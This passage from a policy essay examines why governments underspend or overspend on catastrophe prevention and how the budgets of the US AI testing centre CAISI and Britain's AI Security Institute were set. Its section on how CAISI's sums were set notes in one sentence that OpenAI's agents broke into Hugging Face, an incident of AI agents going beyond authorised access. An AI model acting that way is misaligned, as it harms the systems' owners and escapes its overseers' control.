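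Here s is the chance of surviving a threat without extra spending, v is the share of the budget spent on that threat, and a is the improvement in that chance if the whole budget is spent on it.

Suppose there are only two threats, and humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. The overall chance is 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% looks like the better project, since it adds 40 percentage points while raising the 4% to 9% adds only five. But the results are:

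- Raising 40% to 80%: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%
- Raising 4% to 9%: 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%

The smaller improvement is better because it more than doubles the chance of surviving the first threat, while the larger one doubles the chance of surviving the second.

The 2,072 participants included in the analysis rightly gave more money to threats that responded well to spending. But they gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive, and they spread the money too evenly. Participants who were also shown the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance did no better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the overall risk.

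Multiplying the chances of surviving each threat matters much less at the probabilities most experts give for real catastrophes. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that it makes only a modest difference when each chance is above 90%. Take Ord's estimates of a 10% existential risk from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. A small cut in the AI risk would add only about 8% more to the overall chance of survival than an equal cut in the pandemic risk would (0.97 / 0.90 = 1.08). An official can therefore come close to the best plan by funding whatever reduces risk by the most percentage points per dollar.

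The experiment also could not show that people spend too little in total, because the budget was fixed. The participants were members of the public rather than officials. Every extra dollar spent on a threat bought the same improvement, but in reality the first dollars often achieve the most, which is a good reason to spread money more evenly.

### Why governments wait

An official who judges a danger correctly may still have little to gain from dealing with it. Healy and Malhotra's $7.37 saving came in the election cycle after the spending, when another president might be in office. In a yearly budget, legislators also weigh preparedness against programmes that produce results sooner, and they can cut it without anyone noticing the harm for years.

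Voters may see no benefit from even a very successful prevention programme. Suppose a programme cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through a four-year term without a disaster then rises from about 96% to 98%. Almost every president would see no disaster with or without the programme, so critics can call it a waste and supporters can't point to anyone it saved.

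Countries also have a reason to let others pay for prevention. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of how people think about human extinction, notes the argument that this free riding leads to underinvestment, because countries that don't contribute still benefit. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, spread evenly over the world's population. About 41 of the people saved would be American. At $14.2 million per life, saving them is worth nearly $600 million, so the programme fails a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans. It passes if everyone is counted, even at the $1.6 million per life that NASA's asteroid team used as a worldwide average. An agreement to share the cost would solve this, but each government would still prefer a smaller share.

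Somebody inside the government also has to ask for the money. NASA's asteroid telescope made little progress while it had to compete with science missions for funding, and moved forward once planetary defence had its own budget line. An AI catastrophe could involve hacking, biology, the power grid and the armed forces, so each department can reasonably see most of the problem as another department's job.

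### When fear inflates the budget

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American spending against terrorism had none of these disadvantages. Voters could picture the danger, several agencies were responsible for it, and security at airports was easy to see. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that yearly domestic spending rose by $75 billion over the following decade, from about $25 billion. They worked out how many attacks there would have to be each year, in the absence of any protection, for the increase to pay for itself:

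Attacks needed = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They assumed the extra money halved the risk, which they considered generous because older measures and a more alert public already removed much of it.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
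| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Mueller and Stewart counted 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States in the 12 years after 2001. These terrorists killed 19 people. Many of the plots were small, and the larger ones seem to have been far beyond the plotters' abilities. Officials sometimes claim to have secretly stopped other plots, but when a *Washington Post* reporter asked for examples, even in general terms, she received none.

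The argument is weakest in the bottom row of the table. If the extra spending halved the risk of a nuclear attack on Grand Central, a 3% yearly chance of such an attack would justify the whole increase. Mueller and Stewart consider an attack like this very unlikely, and at a yearly chance of 0.1%, the benefit would be only $2.5 billion. Their conclusion is probably right, but like estimates for AI, it depends partly on the probability of an extreme event, which nobody can measure.

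Cost-effectiveness also differed greatly between programmes, which the overall figure doesn't show. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Assuming that removed 90% of the risk, it would be worthwhile even if an attack like the one in 2001 would otherwise happen only once every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart think they barely reduced the risk.

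Some of the excess came from bad reasoning. In *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an earlier paper in which the two researchers complained that officials concentrated on worst cases and added probabilities when they should have multiplied them. If an attack requires three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but adding the probabilities gives 30%.

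Agencies had their own reasons to ask for more money. Senior officials received a daily list of thousands of possible threats, and one insider said it left them panicked and assuming the worst. An official is probably more likely to lose her job for missing an attack than for buying an unnecessary scanner. The scanner's manufacturer also has a reason to lobby for the purchase, although Mueller and Stewart don't estimate how much lobbying added to total spending.

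Too much spending on one danger can leave too little for another. Healy and Malhotra think preparedness for natural disasters fell in President George W. Bush's first term because of the shift towards terrorism. *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, a paper on why people exaggerate some dangers, notes that people react most strongly to hazards that seem involuntary, uncontrollable and lethal, especially if they affect many people at once. An AI catastrophe would fit this description, so a serious incident might likewise lead policymakers to replace a budget that is too small with one that is too large or pays for the wrong things.

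### Telling neglect from good judgment

Legislators may take a danger seriously but spend little on a prevention programme because they doubt it would help, so a small budget alone does not show that a government is neglecting the risk.

A legislator's reaction to new evidence would help to distinguish the two explanations. If she doubts the programme, a successful trial should make her more willing to fund it, even in a quiet year, but a frightening event that reveals nothing about the programme should not. If she is neglecting the danger, the event will probably affect her more than the trial. By this standard, California's levees look like a case of neglect, since experts had already described the danger and Hurricane Katrina, in Louisiana, didn't weaken any levee in the Central Valley. But Katrina may also have taught Californians how much damage a failed levee can do, so the case isn't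 conclusive.

A government could fund a random selection of rejected flood-prevention projects and compare later damage in those places with damage where projects remained unfunded. This would measure how much an additional dollar of prevention saves, which Healy and Malhotra's average can't show. If the funded projects saved less than they cost, rejecting them was reasonable.

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a programme prevents, but a government could pay for a second testing team for a year and record how many dangerous flaws it finds that the first team missed, and how many of those the developers fix. Legislators would have to say beforehand what result would persuade them to keep paying. If the team did better than that and they still refused, they could no longer cite doubts about whether the money would achieve anything, and would have to name another programme that would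 do more good with the same money.

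## How legislators and agencies set the sums for AI risk

NIST, the standards agency that runs the American AI testing centre, tells Congress what extra money for the centre would buy, but it counts published reports rather than dangerous flaws found and fixed. In 2026, officials and legislators proposed giving the centre, then called CAISI, between $10 million and $100 million a year. They justified these sums mainly by the centre's workload, competition with other countries and what Congress was likely to pass.

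### CAISI's money, step by step

| Date | Who set or proposed the sum | Yearly sum for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Congress, in the law for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| April 2026 | The Trump administration, in its request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| May 2026 | House Appropriations Committee, for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million |
| June 2026 | House science committee, in a bill covering fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million |
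| June 2026 | The bill's sponsor, in an amendment he withdrew | $100 million |

Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the negotiators' statement on the 2026 law, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have met both conditions while giving the centre very little.

Three months later the administration asked for much more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing base at $11 million and requests another $16.053 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by the agency's budget staff, gives the total as $28 million. The difference is probably a $0.947 million adjustment to the base of NIST's whole AI programme. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing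 for a budget hearing, lists that adjustment separately.

This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut the agency's total budget by more than half, to $854 million, partly by ending one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen. It proposed cutting quantum research by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. AI testing was a high priority compared with NIST's other programmes, though it would have received about 3% of the agency's budget.

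NIST's first reason for the increase was America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It also cited growing demand for analysis of the leading Chinese models and for tests of commercial AI systems, including tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing, and another $5 million for research, published evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

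NIST calculated the sum by adding up the costs of new staff and purchases. It wanted 34 more people, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the technical staff would earn about $144,000 or $169,000. NIST put pay and benefits at $5.1 million in the first year, assuming that the new posts would be empty for a quarter of that year on average. Research contracts, equipment, computing and other services made up most of the rest.

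In return, NIST expected the centre to publish eight reports on leading AI models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year instead of five from 2029. That adds up to 54 reports over five years instead of 23. If Congress repeated the increase every year, it would pay about $80 million for 31 extra reports, or $2.6 million each.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, a little over half the request. It also told NIST to use part of that money for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. If the grants took $4 million, the centre would be left with the $11 million that NIST says it already has. In the same report, the committee allowed up to $8 million for training emergency workers to fly drones and up to $6 million for standards to screen orders of synthetic DNA.

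The committee was far more generous to a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The administration had proposed ending the network's $175 million of federal funding, but the committee kept all of it, citing support from both parties and both chambers. The centres have clients around the country who would notice if they closed, while hardly any voter would notice if CAISI published four reports instead of eight, as is usual with preventive work.

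House appropriators approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST to keep the country at the forefront of fields such as quantum science and AI. It has no separate figure for the testing centre.

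By then fiscal 2027 was six weeks old. According to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress had kept the government running with a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and the sums and the conditions attached to them were still unsettled. Agencies normally continue at the previous year's rate under a stopgap, so in early December the centre was still operating on roughly its 2026 budget.

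NIST's case for the increase, the House committee's paragraph on CAISI, the science committee's briefing and the Senate summary give no probability of catastrophe to support their sums. They don't estimate deaths or financial losses from AI either. One of the briefing's three questions for the president's science adviser was how the budget would affect national security and "global dominance of emerging technologies".

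The sums changed little after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because the budget process was already under way. The administration had sent its request in April, and the House committee had voted in May. The first presidential budget that can fully take account of the break-in is the one for fiscal 2028, which was already being prepared in 2026. The Senate committee had time to react, but its published reason for funding AI research was still American competitiveness.

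### The June 2026 markup

The fullest public discussion of the right amount took place on 25 June, when the House science committee met to amend and vote on Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. The bill authorized $20 million a year for six years, twice the centre's current ceiling but $7 million less than the administration had requested for the first year.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call reports that he thought the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure, but he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

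The bill also limited how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, but he acknowledged that the right number wasn't clear and withdrew that amendment too.

The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also wanted more than $20 million. But he asked members to authorize the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", and promised to work with the sponsors on the amount later. The committee then unanimously approved the bill with the $20 million unchanged.

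Obernolte compared the duties in the bill with the money available and concluded that the two didn't match. This is a normal way to draw up a budget, but it needs a description of the job, such as how many models the centre should test, how thoroughly and how quickly. As a rough check, NIST's request works out at about $470,000 for each new post, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, $100 million would pay for around 210 posts, more than twice the 93 in NIST's entire AI programme in 2026. That could be the right size for a centre that tests every leading model before release, but it would be far too big for one that publishes eight reports a year.

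An expected-loss calculation would not have settled the matter. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of the American population, or 34 million people, and each death counts as $14.2 million, the Transportation Department's value. The loss is about $480 trillion. To break even, the centre would have to lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by:

- $20 million / $480 trillion, or about 1 in 24 million
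- $100 million / $480 trillion, or about 1 in 4.8 million

The LEAP experts' median of 0.3% by 2030 is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 1,500, so the larger budget would need to remove only about a three-thousandth of the danger to be worthwhile. Anyone who accepts that median and thinks testing helps at all will probably find both sums worthwhile, and $1 billion as well. Choosing between the two budgets requires knowing what the next $80 million would add to the first $20 million, which again depends on the work the centre would do with it. Obernolte's question was sensible, but he had no costed plan with which to answer it.

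Babin was thinking about votes, and he had good reason not to risk the bill for a larger number. The bill would mainly give the centre a permanent legal basis and a list of duties, which are worth about the same whatever figure is attached, and appropriators could still provide less than the bill allowed. If only the money mattered, a $100 million bill would be a better gamble than a $20 million bill as long as its chance of passing was more than a fifth as high. For example, if the smaller bill had a 60% chance, the larger one would need more than 12%.

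The drawback of his caution is that $20 million could become the starting point for later budgets. The committee could have avoided a flat figure by authorizing, say, $20 million in the first year and $20 million more each year until the total reached $100 million, with a report on the centre's results due before each increase.

### The centre in the autumn, and the next Congress

The centre that Congress was arguing about, now called CAISSI, changed considerably after the markup. Its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. By then, one director had been fired within days of being hired in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

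It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt undermines the only measure in NIST's budget request, the number of reports published. Some work with outside partners has continued. In October Scale AI released a test of AI risks in chemistry, the first product of its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

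Some worry that the White House arrangement could let political appointees alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, in which case a larger budget might buy less protection, because much of the centre's influence depends on outsiders being able to see and trust what it finds.

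Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. If the current Congress extends the stopgap again, they will help decide the centre's 2027 budget. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee voted against the May bill and said it would weaken the country's economic competitiveness, so they may well want more for NIST as a whole. Their plans for the testing centre are harder to predict. The unanimous vote in June suggests that the centre's existence isn't a partisan issue, but Obernolte's bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the session ends. Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis and set safety rules for the most powerful models. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which could make it much harder to pass than a bill about the centre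 alone.

### UK AISI

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on the most capable AI models. It could hardly have based that sum on a workload, because the taskforce had no staff and no tests to run. Ministers compared it with the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and they wanted it to build up British expertise as well as make the technology safe. It became the AI Safety Institute later that year.

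UK AISI received £66 million for 2025-26, and the government then planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029-30, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025-26 prices. That is 16% less than the 2025-26 budget, over a period in which AI systems are likely to become much more capable. The Chancellor's extra money in October 2026 changes this plan, and the need for it suggests that the plan was too rigid for such a fast-moving field.

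The official rationale has shifted towards security. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it emphasised the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. NIST cites the same threats, though British ministers have put less weight on beating foreign competitors. As in the United States, the argument is about what the state needs to be able to test and doesn't depend on a particular probability of disaster.

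The American centre's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News, and the American economy is about eight times as large. Britain therefore spends around 60 times as much on its institute relative to the size of its economy. The two bodies' histories seem to explain this gap better than different views of the danger do, since officials in both countries can read the same surveys and test many of the same models. Britain began with £100 million and has since trimmed it, while the American centre began as a small part of a standards agency and has had to argue for each increase.

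UK AISI also knows its minimum budget several years ahead, so it can offer a researcher a job or a university a grant that lasts until 2029. CAISI didn't learn its ceiling for fiscal 2026 until January, more than three months after the fiscal year began, and the same is happening in fiscal 2027.

### Actual and modelled spending

These budgets are far smaller than the optimal amounts calculated with economic models. In most runs of Jones's model, the optimal amount to spend on reducing AI risk was at least 1% of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year.

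| Yearly spending | Amount | Compared with $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 1/30,000 |
| CAISI, administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | 1/11,000 |
| CAISI, Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 1/3,000 |
| AI research in Shulman and Thornley's package | $1 billion | 1/300 |

UK AISI's £60 million is about a five-hundredth of 1% of Britain's GDP.

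Jones's figure depends on a guess about how well money reduces risk, and correcting the units in his draft lowers it to about $50 billion a year or less, so the first row doesn't prove that the United States underspends by a factor of 30,000. Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion is a more useful comparison because researchers could plausibly spend it. It is 100 times CAISI's budget, though it would pay for research and governance work as well as testing.

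The model also counts everything a society gives up to reduce the risk, whereas the table includes only one agency. Regulation can move the cost to companies. If a law made ten developers each spend $20 million a year on outside testing, the country would spend $200 million more on protection, but the public budget would include only the salaries of enforcement staff. AI companies also pay for their own safety research, probably many times what CAISI receives. Those amounts belong in a comparison with Jones, but companies have no common definition of safety spending, and some safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, also makes the model easier to sell.

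Other public budgets overlap with AI risk. For 2027, NIST asked for $73 million for all its AI work and $85 million for cybersecurity and privacy. The House committee's DNA screening standards would cost up to $6 million and could help stop a bioweapon whether or not AI had designed it. The Senate bill would provide $414 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which protects advanced American technologies from foreign adversaries. Together these come to less than $600 million, about a five-hundredth of Jones's $300 billion, and treating all of it as spending on AI risk would be a large overcount. Defence and intelligence agencies would add to the total, but much of their AI spending is meant to make weapons and analysis more effective, which might increase the danger.

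A new agency can also absorb only so much money at once. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, and the agency committed $38 million of it, about three-quarters. It had 81 AI posts but only the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. An appropriation can therefore be much larger than the work it leads to, although the government restricted hiring that year, so the gap doesn't prove that NIST had nothing useful to buy. An agency with no permanent director, whose top technical salaries are well below what AI companies pay, would struggle to spend $1 billion sensibly next year. That is a reason to increase the budget in steps, and to lift the cap on experts before raising it very far.

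### Too little, enough, or for the wrong things

Nearly everyone who has commented publicly on CAISI's budget wants it to be larger. In an April letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked Congress to raise funding for NIST and CAISI above the 2026 level (ARI, 2026). They didn't name a sum. They argued that testing would help the United States keep its technological lead and would build public trust in AI, as well as protect people from harm.

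One of the letter's signatories was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The letter doesn't mention extinction. Its signatories also included a software industry association and the business software company Workday, and they could all support an argument about American leadership. That argument had also worked before. When Congress increased NIST's budget for 2026, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the increase showed that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI".

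A weakness of that strategy is that money Congress provides for competition can go to whatever helps competition most. If tests began to show that a leading American model was too dangerous to release, that finding would conflict with the purpose of a centre funded to promote the adoption of American AI, and the people who had argued for its budget on those grounds would struggle to defend it.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. The company has experience with such tests, so its opinion deserves some weight, but it also has an obvious interest in testing that is voluntary for companies and paid for by taxpayers.

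Defenders of a $10 million budget are harder to find. The administration asked for almost three times that amount, and even the House appropriators, who came closest to the current level, proposed an increase. The best argument for a small budget is that the centre has few powers. President Trump asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply. If companies can ignore the centre's findings, doubling the number of tests may change little. American car safety regulators, by contrast, publish their crash tests and set standards that manufacturers have to meet, so it is clearer how spending on crash tests makes cars safer.

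That argument is about how the money is used, and the same doubt applies to parts of the proposed increases. The chip grants in the House bill might help the government keep track of powerful computers, but they would take money from testing. NIST's $5 million is for evaluations and for promoting AI that reflects American values, but only the evaluations have an obvious connection to catastrophe. People who think society should concentrate on withstanding attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, might prefer to spend the next $10 million on DNA screening or on securing hospitals and power grids.

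On the available evidence, $10 million is too little for a centre that is supposed to test the leading American and Chinese models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Under NIST's plan, that budget pays for four or five reports a year, while a single developer can release several models in two months. The case for $100 million is weaker because nobody has described the work it would pay for. Appointing a permanent director and resuming publication of its test results would cost very little, and without both Congress cannot tell whether the present $10 million is well spent.
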